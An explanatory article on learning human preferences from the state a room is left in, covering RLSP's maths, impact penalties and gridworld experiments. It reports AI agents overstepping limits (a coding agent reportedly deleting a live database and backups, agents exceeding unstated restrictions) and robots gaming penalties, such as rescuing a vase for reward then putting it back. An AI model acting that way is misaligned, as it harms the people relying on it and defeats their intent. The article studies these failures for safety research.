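# Inferring preferences from the state of the world left by past human action

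## Why an arranged environment is evidence of what people want

People arrange the places where they live and work, and those arrangements hold clues to what they want. A line of work in artificial intelligence, with related work in cognitive science, tries to infer people's preferences from the state in which they leave the world. The learner gets only a snapshot, of a room for example, and has to work out what someone must have cared about for the room to look that way, without watching anyone act or asking any questions.

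*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of Alice, who asks her household robot to go to a purple door. The shortest path runs over a vase that Alice forgot to mention, so a robot that only counts reaching the door walks straight through it. But the vase was intact when the robot arrived, even though Alice had been moving around the room for some time. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019), a blog post on the same work, argues that if Alice had wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it, and if she hadn't cared either way, she would probably have knocked it over at some point. So she presumably wants it intact. The same argument doesn't show how Alice feels about the room's carpets, because the room would look the same whatever she thought of them.

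People infer preferences from an arranged environment without effort. Lindner and Shah (2021), in *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, imagine walking into a room that contains an elaborate house of cards. Almost anyone would start to move carefully. The visitor reasons that cards don't stack themselves, so someone put in a lot of work, and nobody does that for a thing they don't care about. Past experience can't explain the caution, because most people have never seen a giant house of cards, and evolution can't either, because our ancestors didn't come across them. Lindner and Shah concede in a footnote that some visitors will want to knock it down at once, but even those visitors know that they would be destroying something.

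### The things nobody thinks to mention

Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest that Alice forgot the vase because people have a great many preferences like this one and are so used to having them satisfied that they stop noticing them. They give the example of a robot waiter that earns one point per dish served, with an incentive to hurry. The waiter has a reason to track oil across clean furniture, knock over the wine cabinet on its way past, and keep serving through a power cut. Whoever wrote the scoring rule was thinking about dinner and had no reason to think about the wine cabinet, because nothing had ever happened to it.

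Shah and colleagues compare this to the frame problem, a difficulty in logic-based AI that goes back to McCarthy and Hayes's *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. If someone paints a red object blue and then carries it into the garden, a program that reasons from those two rules can deduce that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. Somebody has to add a rule that moving an object doesn't change its colour, and with M actions and N properties, almost M × N such rules are needed.

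Logicians have more or less solved that version, with formalisms that let a program assume that things stay as they are unless it has evidence to the contrary. Their solution doesn't carry over to the robot's version, which is only an analogy. Alice's robot can predict that its route will break the vase, but it has no information that this would be bad. Penalising every change, as the impact penalties in a later section do, isn't enough either, because Alice wants some things changed.

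Recent tests of software agents built on language models show how common the problem is. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, gave agents the same office and command-line tasks with instructions that either stated or omitted the restrictions that applied, such as which data they were allowed to open. Agents finished the work about as often without the stated restrictions (77.5% of runs) as with them (77.0%), but the share of runs that kept to the restrictions fell from 98.7% to 4.7%. The scoring held agents to rules that nobody had told them, so the 4.7% figure is a little unfair to them. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested coding agents on vaguely worded maintenance jobs. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where the agents acted at all, they touched the wrong object or did more than the job required. The paper cites a real case from the same year,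 in which an agent working on a test system for the company PocketOS reportedly deleted the live database and its backups.

Those benchmarks measure how agents handle missing instructions, but not whether the agents could have found the missing information in their surroundings. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) come closer to measuring this in *Implicit Intelligence*. Each of their 205 scenarios contains an unstated requirement that an agent could discover by looking around before acting. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space does not mean active projects or files without a backup, and the agent can check for both. The best model they tested, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios. They kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, so the score understates how well those models would do on ordinary requests. Newer models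 have since replaced the ones they tested.

### States, rewards and imperfect choices

Turning the argument about the vase into a calculation requires a few concepts, most of them from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act so as to collect reward. A state is a full description of the environment at one moment, including where Alice is standing and whether the vase is whole. An action is something she can do in that state, such as taking a step to the left. The dynamics are the rules by which the environment changes, including the rule that a broken vase stays broken. They are written P(s′ | s, a), the probability of ending up in state s′ after action a in state s.

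A reward function gives each state a score and stands for what a person wants. Shah and colleagues build theirs from features, which are measured aspects of a state, each with a weight:

r(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …

Suppose f₁ counts broken vases, and f₂ is 1 when the robot is at the purple door and 0 otherwise. Weights of −5 and +1 describe someone who would like the robot at the door, but not if that means breaking a vase. Alice's instruction, taken literally, corresponds to weights of 0 and +1. Learning her preferences then means finding the list of weights, θ. This drastically simplifies what a person wants. For example, a learner with no feature for wine bottles can never find out that anyone values them. A weighted sum is still a normal way to set up the problem, and *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses the same one.

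A policy is a rule for acting: for each state, the probability of each action. Since people don't always do what is best for them, the learner needs a model of imperfect choice, and the usual one is Boltzmann-rational choice, in which the probability of an option grows exponentially with its value to the chooser:

P(option) ∝ exp(β × value)

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out that psychologists and economists use the same formula. The number β sets how reliably a person chooses the better option. If one route is worth 2 to Alice and the other is worth 1, then at β = 0 she picks at random, at β = 1 she takes the better route about 73% of the time, and at β = 3 about 95%. A route's value includes everything she can expect to collect from that point on, not just the next step. When little is at stake, Alice's choices are close to random, so a room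 holds little evidence of her mild preferences.

The last two concepts are the prior, which is how plausible a set of weights was before the learner saw anything, and the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if those weights were the true ones. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(θ | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | θ) × P(θ)

In an example with invented numbers, the robot starts with three equally likely hypotheses: Alice wants the vase whole, she doesn't care, or she wants it broken. The probability that the vase survives until the robot arrives is 0.98 under the first hypothesis, 0.4 under the second and 0.02 under the third. After seeing the vase intact, the robot assigns the hypotheses probabilities of about 70%, 29% and 1%. If the vase were instead on a high shelf, where it would survive with probability 0.9 even if Alice didn't care, the first hypothesis would drop to 52% and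 indifference would rise to 47%.

Shah and Krasheninnikov overstate their case a little when they say the only consistent explanation is that Alice cares about the vase. If she had wanted to break it, it would almost certainly be broken. The intact vase is also evidence that she isn't indifferent to it, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely a careless person would have been to break it by then.

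### From watching someone to looking at what they left

Researchers developed most of these methods for recorded behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner receives demonstrations, which are sequences of states and actions, and looks for a reward function that would make those actions likely. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave two motives for the idea in 2000, which were to model how humans and animals learn and to give an artificial agent a reward function that would let it behave well on its own. The standard assumption is that the person acts close to optimally. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) calls this a big limitation when the person is still learning the task.

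The likelihood of a demonstration is easy to write down. It is the product, over every step in the recording, of the probability that the person would choose that action and the probability that the environment would respond as it did. If the recording shows Alice taking a detour around the vase, the detour itself is the evidence of what she wants.

Now the learner sees only the room, with no film of what happened in it. Alice, the demonstrator, began in an unobserved start state, s_-T, acted for T steps (the horizon), and left behind the observed state, s_0. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen et al., 2023) explains that this is difficult because the usual methods compute how likely the actions were under each goal, and here there are no actions to put into the formula. The learner has to infer the past along with the preference, which means weighing all the histories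 that could have ended in s_0. The next section goes through that calculation.

A video without action labels, such as a clip of someone cooking, is an intermediate case. It shows the pan moving but doesn't record what the cook's muscles did. It does keep the order of events, and a viewer can usually infer the action from the change between frames. The paper *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes its problem as a more restricted form of this one, with a single state or a handful of states instead of a video.

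A goal picture looks more like s_0, since it too is a single state. Suppose a designer shows a robot a photograph of a laid table and tells it to make the table look like that. The designer chose the photograph to convey what the robot should bring about, whereas nobody chose s_0 for the robot's benefit. It is the state of the room on the day the robot started work, including the dust and the half-finished washing-up as well as the vase. Jeon and colleagues nevertheless suggest treating s_0 as Alice's implicit choice from all the states she could have brought about. Shoes in a neat row by the entrance, for example, are there because someone lined them up. They also warn that, with any implicit choice, the learner has to guess which options the person had, and a wrong guess can spoil the inference.

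### What to leave alone and what to do

The vase is evidence of something the robot should not do. Shah and Krasheninnikov also describe a basket of apples near an apple tree. Apples don't get into baskets on their own, so Alice must have picked them. A robot could reasonably conclude that she wants apples harvested, and then pick more.

Both inferences rest on effort. A state that took effort to produce or maintain would not have come about under most of the reward functions Alice might have had, so observing it helps narrow down which one she has. Keeping a fragile vase whole for months in a busy room takes some effort, and so does filling a basket. But dust would have settled on the vase without any effort, whatever Alice wanted, so the learner should conclude nothing from it about whether she likes dust.

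The evidence is better for the vase than for the apples, though. Shah's 2020 dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, analyses the problem mathematically and finds that the state of the world is particularly well suited to inferring what should not change, which people are also likely to forget to specify. Every time Alice walked past the vase without breaking it, she added a little evidence that she wanted it intact. The basket shows only what she has done so far, and a full basket might equally mean that she now has all the apples she needs. Things that people want done but haven't managed to do leave even less evidence. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot can't tell from the mess how clean Bob would like the room to be.

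Another reason to keep the two apart is that Alice may have been heading for a different door that day, and the robot should not repeat her errand. Shah and Krasheninnikov would like to split the inferred reward into a task part ("go to the black door") and a frame part ("don't break the vase"), so that the robot could add only the frame part to its own instructions. They expect people to share much of the frame part but have different tasks, which might let a learner separate the two parts. In 2019 they left this as a suggestion for later work.

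### Where the idea came from

The idea first appeared in a 2018 workshop paper, *The Implicit Preference Information in an Initial State*. Rohin Shah, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Jordan Alexander, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, working at the University of California, Berkeley, published the full version in 2019. They introduced an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), and tested it in rooms a few squares across. They gave the learner the exact dynamics and picked the features by hand. They acknowledged that these assumptions were unrealistic, but they wanted to show that the initial state contains information about preferences. Shah's dissertation extended the theory in 2020, and in 2021 Lindner and colleagues published Deep RLSP, which replaces the exact calculation with learned models and works on simulated robots.

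The first of two questions running through all of this work is how much a state reveals about people's preferences. The calculations about the vase on the shelf suggest that the answer will vary greatly between objects, depending on what the person could have disturbed.

A learner also needs to know who or what produced the state it sees. Lindner and colleagues want it to separate the parts of a state that the user deliberately designed from the parts she couldn't control. In the 2019 paper, the learner can do this because it knows the environment's dynamics. A robot that knows that dust settles by itself, but that apples don't get into baskets by themselves, can attribute only the apples to Alice. A robot that had to learn such facts could get them wrong, and might then conclude that Alice wanted the dust. Real rooms also tend to have more than one person in them, so what the robot sees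 may not be Alice's doing alone.

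## How a reward is calculated from one observed state

Shah and Krasheninnikov begin with a method that would need an impossibly fast computer. It simulates what Alice would do under every reward function she could have and keeps the functions that tend to lead to the observed state. RLSP reaches much the same result with less computation. It uses a formula for p(s_0 | θ), the probability of the observed state if Alice's reward weights are θ, and adjusts θ to make that probability as high as possible.

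Suppose, in an example with invented numbers, that a vase starts out intact. At each of three steps, Alice goes either around it or through it, and a broken vase stays broken. The reward at every time step, including the last, is a weight w times the feature "broken", which is 1 if the vase is broken and 0 otherwise. The weight is negative if Alice wants the vase whole and 0 if she doesn't care. After the third step, the robot arrives and finds the vase intact.

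### How Alice would act under given weights

To calculate anything, the learner needs a forecast of Alice's behaviour for whatever weights it is trying out. The value of a move depends on what she will do afterwards, so the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. Shah and colleagues use a model from Brian Ziebart's work on IRL, called maximum causal entropy, with two linked quantities:

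Q_t(s, a) = θ·f(s) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′)

V_t(s) = ln Σ_a exp Q_t(s, a)

Q is the value of taking action a in state s at time t. It adds the score of the current state to the average value of wherever the action leads. V is the value of being in state s before choosing. For a perfect chooser, V would simply be the largest Q. The logarithm of the summed exponentials is a "soft" maximum, as Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put it. It is close to the largest Q when one action is far ahead, and noticeably above it when several are about equal. The policy follows from the two:

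π_t(a | s) = exp(Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s))

This is Boltzmann-rational choice with β fixed at 1. For w = −1, the recursion gives these values:

| Steps left | Value if intact | Value if broken | Chance that Alice goes around an intact vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.61 | −1.92 | 89% |
| 2 | 0.49 | −1.61 | 83% |
| 1 | 0.31 | −1.31 | 73% |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | – |

With one step left, going around leads to a value of 0 and going through leads to −1, so Alice goes around with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. The row above uses the values from that row, and so on up. (Shah and colleagues also give Alice an action at s_0 itself, but it comes too late to change what the robot sees and drops out.)

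Alice gets more careless as the robot's arrival approaches, because a vase broken at the first step counts against her in three scored time steps, while one broken at the last step counts against her in only one. The recursion ends at s_0, as if she stopped caring about the vase then. This is a strange assumption, since she will go on living in the room.

The second column contains positive values, even though no state in this example has a positive score, because the soft maximum adds a bonus for having options. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that the economist John Rust co-wrote, Rust derived the same equations in the 1980s with a different interpretation. His decision-maker always picks the best option, but partly for temporary reasons that an observer can't see. For example, Alice might be carrying a heavy tray today. If those reasons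 add random amounts to her options, drawn from a type 1 extreme value distribution, her choices look Boltzmann-rational to the observer. The bonus then makes sense, because having more options makes it more likely that one suits her today. In the machine-learning version, Alice gets a reward for being unpredictable, and according to the survey it is unclear why anyone would want that.

The bonus can affect how Alice acts even when she is indifferent to the vase (w = 0). In the illustration, she has two possible moves after the vase breaks. If she had only one, she would go around the vase 75% of the time at the first step, by the same equations, because that leaves her more moves later. The vase would then survive all three steps with probability 1/4 instead of 1/8.

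### From one history to all of them

Once the learner has a policy, it can work out the probability of any complete history τ, meaning a start state followed by all the actions and states up to s_0:

p(τ | θ) = p(s_-T) × Π_t π_t(a_t | s_t) P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

The probability of a history is the likelihood it would have as a recorded demonstration, multiplied by the probability of its start state. In the vase example the environment is deterministic, so only the probabilities of Alice's choices matter. With w = −1, the history in which she goes around three times has probability 0.892 × 0.835 × 0.731, or about 0.544.

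The robot didn't see the history, so the learner adds up the probabilities of every history that ends in the observed state:

p(s_0 | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), over all τ that end in s_0

Only one history leaves the vase intact, so the sum has a single term. If the robot had found the vase broken, the sum would have had seven terms, because Alice can break the vase at the first step and then move in four different ways, break it at the second step and then move in two ways, or break it at the third step.

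A result in Gleave and Toyer's primer offers a way to check the figure. When the environment is deterministic and the start state is fixed, the probability of each history is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The intact history has a total reward of 0. One history has a single broken time step, two have two and four have three, so

P(intact) = 1 / (1 + e^w + 2e^(2w) + 4e^(3w))

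This gives 0.125 for w = 0, 0.544 for w = −1 and 0.010 for w = +1, which matches the recursion. The shortcut does not work in a random environment. Gleave and Toyer show that using it there amounts to modelling a gambler, who tries a risky shorter route because one possible outcome is very good.

### Which way to move the weights

RLSP searches for θ by gradient ascent, because with more than a few features there are too many combinations of weights to try and compare. The gradient measures how quickly ln p(s_0 | θ) rises as each weight rises, and the algorithm repeatedly moves the weights a small distance in the direction of the gradient.

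The gradient of the sum over histories has a convenient form:

∇ ln p(s_0 | θ) = Σ p(past | s_0, θ) × ∇ ln p(τ | θ)

Its derivation uses two rules. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and the gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Dividing by p(s_0 | θ) turns each history's probability into its probability given what the robot sees. The gradient of a history's log probability is the one ordinary IRL would use if someone had recorded that history as a demonstration. The algorithm therefore averages these IRL gradients over every history that could have led to the observed state, weighting each by how probable that history is given the state.

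For a single history, the start state and the dynamics don't depend on θ, so only Alice's choices contribute. Let F_t(s) be the expected feature counts from state s at time t until the end, under the current policy. Shah and colleagues show that F_t(s) is exactly the slope of V_t(s), and that each choice contributes

g(s_t, a_t) = f(s_t) + E[F_{t+1}(s′)] − F_t(s_t)

Each choice contributes the forecast just after Alice makes it minus the forecast just before. In the vase example with w = 0, she has an even chance of hitting the vase at each step, so the forecast number of time steps with a broken vase starts at 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.875 = 2.125. Each time she chooses to go around the vase, the forecast falls, first to 1.25, then to 0.5 and then to 0. Her three choices therefore contribute −0.875, −0.75 and −0.5, which add up to −2.125. In a deterministic environment the intermediate forecasts always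 cancel, so the sum is the feature count in the history minus the count expected from the same start, here 0 − 2.125.

The gradient is negative, so the learner lowers the weight on "broken" and recalculates:

| Weight on "broken" | P(intact at the end) | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.010 | −2.765 |
| 0 | 0.125 | −2.125 |
| −1 | 0.544 | −0.820 |
| −2 | 0.846 | −0.202 |
| −5 | 0.993 | −0.007 |

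The expectation over s′ in the formula for g matters when the environment is random. Suppose a draught could have toppled the vase whatever Alice did, but didn't. She couldn't have known that when she chose her route, so g averages over both outcomes, which keeps the luck from counting as evidence of what she wanted. With many recorded demonstrations, such luck evens out, and Ziebart's simpler formula is good enough. Shah and colleagues had only one observed state, so they derived the exact version. Lindner and Shah later returned to plain counts in Deep RLSP, arguing that the correction takes a lot of computation and averages to zero.

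If the robot finds the vase broken, it has to average over seven possible pasts. At w = 0 they are all equally likely and contain 17 broken time steps in total, an average of about 2.43. Subtracting the forecast of 2.125 gives a gradient of only +0.30. A broken vase is much weaker evidence than an intact one, because an indifferent Alice would probably have broken it anyway. The probabilities of the pasts also change with θ. At w = 0, the learner gives a 57% probability to the vase having broken at the first step. At w = −1 that falls to 24%, and an accident at the last step becomes the most likely explanation, at 44%.

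Carpets get no weight if Alice's walking on them leaves no mark and has nothing to do with the vase. The pasts that end in s_0 then contain, on average, as many carpet steps as the forecast, so the difference is zero whatever the carpet's weight. If the way around the vase ran over a carpet, the pasts with an intact vase would contain extra carpet steps, and the learner would infer that Alice likes carpets. Shah and colleagues got a small spurious weight of this kind in one of their test rooms.

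### Adding up the pasts without listing them

Eight histories are easy to list, but if Alice has four possible moves and a horizon of 100 steps, there are about 10⁶⁰. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* (Kangasrääsiö and Kaski, 2017) addresses a more general problem with the same growth, in which the learner sees only a summary of each journey. In its example, a researcher knows how long Alice's commute takes but not which route she chose, and wants to know what scenery she likes. The exact likelihood is again a sum over every path that fits the observation. On grids of 9 by 9 and 11 by 11 cells, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski had to leave out journeys of more than 12 moves to keep the exact calculation feasible.

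Kangasrääsiö and Kaski avoided this problem by simulating 1,000 random journeys for each candidate reward and comparing the results with the data. Over 30 runs, this recovered the rewards about as accurately as the exact sum. The method would suit RLSP poorly, though, because RLSP can use a simulated history only if it ends in exactly the observed state. In the vase example at w = 0, one in eight histories would do so, but in a room with dozens of movable objects, almost none would. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski also warn that a sample may contain no path that could have produced the observation.

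Shah and colleagues use dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to small ones. Histories that pass through the same state at the same time have the same possible futures, so the algorithm can merge them. It goes backwards through time once to compute V, Q and F, and then forwards once, keeping two entries for each state. One is the probability that Alice is in that state:

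p(s_{t+1}) = Σ p(s_t) π_t(a_t | s_t) P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

The other is a running total of the contributions g, which weights each history by its probability:

G_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) = Σ π_t(a_t | s_t) P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) × [p(s_t) g(s_t, a_t) + G_t(s_t)]

Both sums run over every state and action that could have come just before. G starts at zero, and the gradient is G_0(s_0) / p(s_0). For the intact vase at w = 0, p goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, while G goes from 0 to −0.4375, −0.40625 and −0.265625. Dividing the last G by the last p gives −2.125 again.

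In a deterministic room with 1,000 states, four actions and 100 steps, each pass looks at 400,000 moves, which a laptop can do in moments. But the number of states also grows exponentially with the number of objects. Twenty objects that can each be in one of two conditions have more than a million combinations, not counting Alice's position. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes this "curse of dimensionality" as a problem for both economists and machine-learning researchers. The exact version of RLSP therefore only works in very small worlds, which is why Deep RLSP simulates backwards from s_0 instead.

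### How strongly Alice cares

In the table of weights, the probability of an intact vase keeps rising as w falls. It is higher at −5 than at −2, and would be higher still at −50. The most likely weight is therefore minus infinity, and the algorithm would keep lowering w by ever smaller amounts if nothing stopped it. An intact vase can't show that Alice cares only moderately about it. To learn that, the robot would need to see her risk the vase for the sake of something else.

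Shah and colleagues deal with this through the prior. They use a Gaussian, or bell curve, which makes large weights implausible in advance, and they add the slope of its logarithm to the gradient. The algorithm then settles where the pull of the evidence balances the pull of the prior. With a prior centred on zero, the illustration gives these answers:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Inferred weight on "broken" |
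|---|---|
| 1 | −0.92 |
| 2 | −1.54 |
| 10 | −3.46 |

The value −3.46 is negative because of the vase, but its size depends largely on the choice of prior, so it does not measure how much Alice cares about her vase.

More data may not settle the size either. In a typical run with two features, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski could estimate the ratio between the two rewards well, but their overall scale stayed uncertain. In RLSP, the scale also reflects how reliably Alice acts. Since β is fixed at 1, doubling every weight has the same effect on her behaviour as keeping the weights and making her twice as consistent. A weight of −2 could mean that Alice minds breakages a lot, or that she minds them half as much and rarely makes mistakes.

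A single best estimate does not show this uncertainty. An appendix to the 2019 paper describes a version of the algorithm that returns the whole posterior, meaning the plausible weights and their probabilities. It starts from a random θ, proposes a nearby θ′, solves the soft value recursion for θ′, and compares the two by their scores, p(s_0 | θ) × p(θ). It moves to θ′ if θ′ scores higher, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new score to the old one. After many rounds, the list of weights it has held approximates the posterior. In the vase example with a standard deviation of 1, the posterior has a mean of about −1 and gives roughly an 8% chance that w is positive, which would mean that Alice wanted the vase broken but had not yet broken it.

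A robot could use that 8% to decide when to ask her. But Shah and colleagues found the sampler slower and noisier than gradient ascent in early trials. They averaged its output into a single set of weights in any case, and didn't test the sampler further.

### Counting the chances to break the vase

How much the robot learns from an intact vase depends on how many chances Alice had to break it. After one step, an intact vase is only 1.5 times as probable if w = −1 as if w = 0. This ratio rises to 4.4 after three steps and about 440 after ten. Nearly all of the increase between three and ten steps comes from the w = 0 case, where the probability of an intact vase falls to 1 in 1,024. If w = −1, that probability falls only from 0.54 to 0.43.

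Steps that Alice spends nowhere near the vase give no evidence about whether she cares about it. If she never came close, the vase would be intact with probability 1 whatever she wanted, and the gradient would be zero. If her starting state is unknown, the learner averages over the possible start states, weighted by p(s_-T). If there is an even chance that she spent all three steps in another part of the house, the intact vase is only about 1.4 times as probable under w = −1 as under w = 0.

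The illustration exaggerates how destructive indifference is. An indifferent Alice flips a coin at every step, but real people who don't care about vases still mostly walk around them, because walking into furniture hurts. If a careless person knocked the vase over on one pass in a hundred, it would have a 97% chance of surviving three passes, and that chance would fall to 5% only after about 300. An afternoon is therefore too short for an intact vase to be good evidence that people care about it, but it can be good evidence after months in a busy hallway.

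Treating s_0 as Alice's implicit choice, as Jeon and colleagues do, loses most of this effect. In their likelihood, the value of each end state is the average reward of the pasts that lead to it, with every such past counting equally, and Alice picks by the Boltzmann rule. In the vase example there are two end states, so with β = 1

P(intact) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.43w))

where 2.43 is the average number of broken time steps in the seven pasts that end with a broken vase. An indifferent Alice now leaves the vase intact half the time, not one time in eight, because the formula ignores how many more ways there are to break a vase than to spare it. However many chances she had, that half stays the same, so the intact vase can never be more than twice as probable under any other weight as it is under indifference. Jeon and colleagues wanted one formula to cover many kinds of human feedback, and they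 acknowledge that fitting this one in meant modifying the original method. For learning from what Alice left undisturbed, RLSP's sum over pasts is the better tool.

### Why the dynamics and the features have to come first

The calculation uses the dynamics both to predict what Alice would do and to compute the probability of each history, so a mistake in them carries over into the inferred reward. Suppose the probability that walking through the vase breaks it is wrongly set to one in ten. The predicted probability that the vase survives an indifferent Alice is then 0.95³, or 86%. An intact vase can therefore be at most 1.17 times as probable under some other weight as under indifference, compared with up to eight times under the correct dynamics, so the robot learns almost nothing from seeing it.

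The robot can't correct the mistake by observing the room, because a single state doesn't show what leads to what. Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot in an unfamiliar environment could learn, while it acts, a model of how things change, and revise its view of the past as the model improves. The formula also assumes that Alice took every action in the history.

The learner also needs a short list of features in advance. Lindner and Shah explain that letting a neural network assign any score to any state is likely to fail, because one state holds too little information to show which features matter. The network can end up assigning a reward of 1 to s_0 and 0 to every other state.

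A reward for being in exactly the observed state, s_0, fits almost perfectly. If Alice wanted that state strongly enough, she would steer towards it, and in a deterministic room she would reach it nearly every time. No other explanation could make s_0 more probable. But the same kind of reward would fit any other state equally well. If the robot had found the vase in pieces and the curtains on the floor, it would have concluded with the same confidence that Alice wanted them that way.

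This reward is also useless as guidance because every state other than s_0 scores zero, so a smashed vase is no worse than a newspaper moved to another chair. By contrast, a weight on "number of broken vases" applies to states the robot has never seen, including rooms with other vases.

IRL from demonstrations has a better-known degenerate answer, a reward of zero everywhere. If people always act optimally, a zero reward explains any behaviour, because every action is equally good. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski mention this as a reason to be wary of single best estimates. Assuming Boltzmann-rational choice rules out the zero reward, because an Alice with no preferences would act at random and leave the vase whole only one time in eight. But this assumption doesn't rule out "prefer exactly s_0", which predicts the observed state better than indifference does.

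The problem would return if the list of features were long enough. If the list included the exact position of every object, some combination of weights would again single out s_0. The prior helps by keeping weights near zero unless the evidence moves them, but the main protection is a short, sensible list. Whoever included "broken" had already decided that people might mind breakage, so the state of the vase was needed only as evidence of whether Alice does.

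## Experiments in small simulated rooms

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five gridworlds, which are simulated rooms divided into squares, where a robot moves one square at a time. These are still the most direct test of the idea. The robot did what Alice would have wanted in four of them. In the fifth, the method had no evidence to work with.

The researchers would have learned little from watching a robot that followed only the inferred reward. RLSP assumes that Alice was pursuing a goal and ended up in s_0, so the weights it finds tend to make s_0 one of the highest-reward states. A robot that starts in s_0 and can stand still will usually do so.

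The robot in these experiments also has a task. Each world has a start state, an observed state s_0, a true reward that covers everything Alice wants, and a specified reward that leaves part of it out. In the room with the vase, according to Lindner and Shah, the specified reward has a weight of 1 on being at the purple door, and the true reward adds a weight of −1 on broken vases. The robot infers Alice's weights from s_0, adds them to the specified reward, and uses the sum to plan its route. Its score is its expected true reward as a fraction of the maximum any robot could expect.

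Adding two rewards requires choosing a weight, λ, that sets how much each one counts. Shah and colleagues tuned λ for RLSP and for every method they compared it with. This makes the comparison fair, but a robot in a real home would have no score to tune λ against.

### Two ways to penalise change

One comparison policy follows only the specified reward, which shows what happens when the robot takes its task literally. The other two add an impact penalty, which lowers the robot's reward whenever it causes change or loses options. Neither penalty involves inferring what Alice wants.

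The simpler penalty measures how far the features have moved from their values in s_0:

r(s) = θ_spec · f(s) − λ‖f(s) − f(s_0)‖

A broken vase changes the feature that counts broken vases, so it costs something. A repaired vase would cost just as much.

The other penalty is relative reachability, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. It compares the states the robot can still get to with the states it could have got to if it had done nothing. Let R(x → y) be 1 if the robot can get from state x to state y, and 0 if it can't. Let b_t be the state the world would be in at time t if the robot had stood still all along. The penalty is then

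d(s_t) = (1/N) Σ_y max(R(b_t → y) − R(s_t → y), 0)

where N is the number of states. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a room has 20 squares to stand on and one vase, which makes 40 states. After the vase breaks, the robot can never again reach the 20 states in which it is whole, so the penalty is 0.5. Moving a chair costs nothing if the robot can move it back.

Krakovna and colleagues wanted a measure that would count a hundred broken vases as worse than one. An older measure, which only checks whether the robot can still get back to the baseline state, gives the maximum penalty for either. Relative reachability does better, but only somewhat. In a room with ten vases, breaking the first makes half of all states unreachable and breaking all ten makes 99.9% unreachable, so the penalty for breaking all ten is only about twice the penalty for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest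 giving some states more weight than others, perhaps using human feedback, but then the penalty would require some information about preferences after all.

A related measure, attainable utility, replaces the list of states with a list of arbitrary reward functions. It penalises the robot for the average change in how well it could do on each of them.

Any such penalty also needs a baseline to compare with, and Krakovna and colleagues showed how much the choice affects a robot's behavior. In one of their gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person who will eat it. When they used the starting state as the baseline, a robot with a relative reachability penalty took the dish off the belt because eating it is irreversible. They call this behavior interference.

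Comparing with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing solves that problem, but it can create another. In a second world, the robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. Some versions of the penalty made it take the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the robot had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues avoided this by comparing only with what would have happened if the robot had skipped its latest action. They admit that this comparison can miss side effects. If a robot is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash, so the robot gets no extra penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

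Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with a version of relative reachability that compares outcomes with those of doing nothing throughout and ignores how long it takes to reach a state. This was a strong method to test RLSP against, because in the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues it was one of the versions that avoided both interference and putting the vase back.

### A vase in the way and a train on a track

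The five worlds contain six tasks, because one of them comes in an easy and a hard version. These are the results:

| Task | Specified reward alone | Penalty on changed features | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple collection | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
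| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The first room is the one with Alice, the purple door and the forgotten vase. Its features are the number of broken vases, whether someone is on a carpet, and whether someone is at each of the doors. RLSP gave broken vases a negative weight, and the robot walked around the vase. It also gave carpets a small positive weight, because the routes Alice could have taken to her door mostly crossed them. Both penalty methods also protected the vase, so this room shows that RLSP works but not that it is needed.

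The second room adds a toy train that runs along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. There is a feature for a broken train and one for each position the train can be in. The robot trying to keep the features unchanged immediately walked over and broke the train, because that stopped the position features from changing at every step. This is another case of the sushi problem, but here the robot has to destroy something to stop the change.

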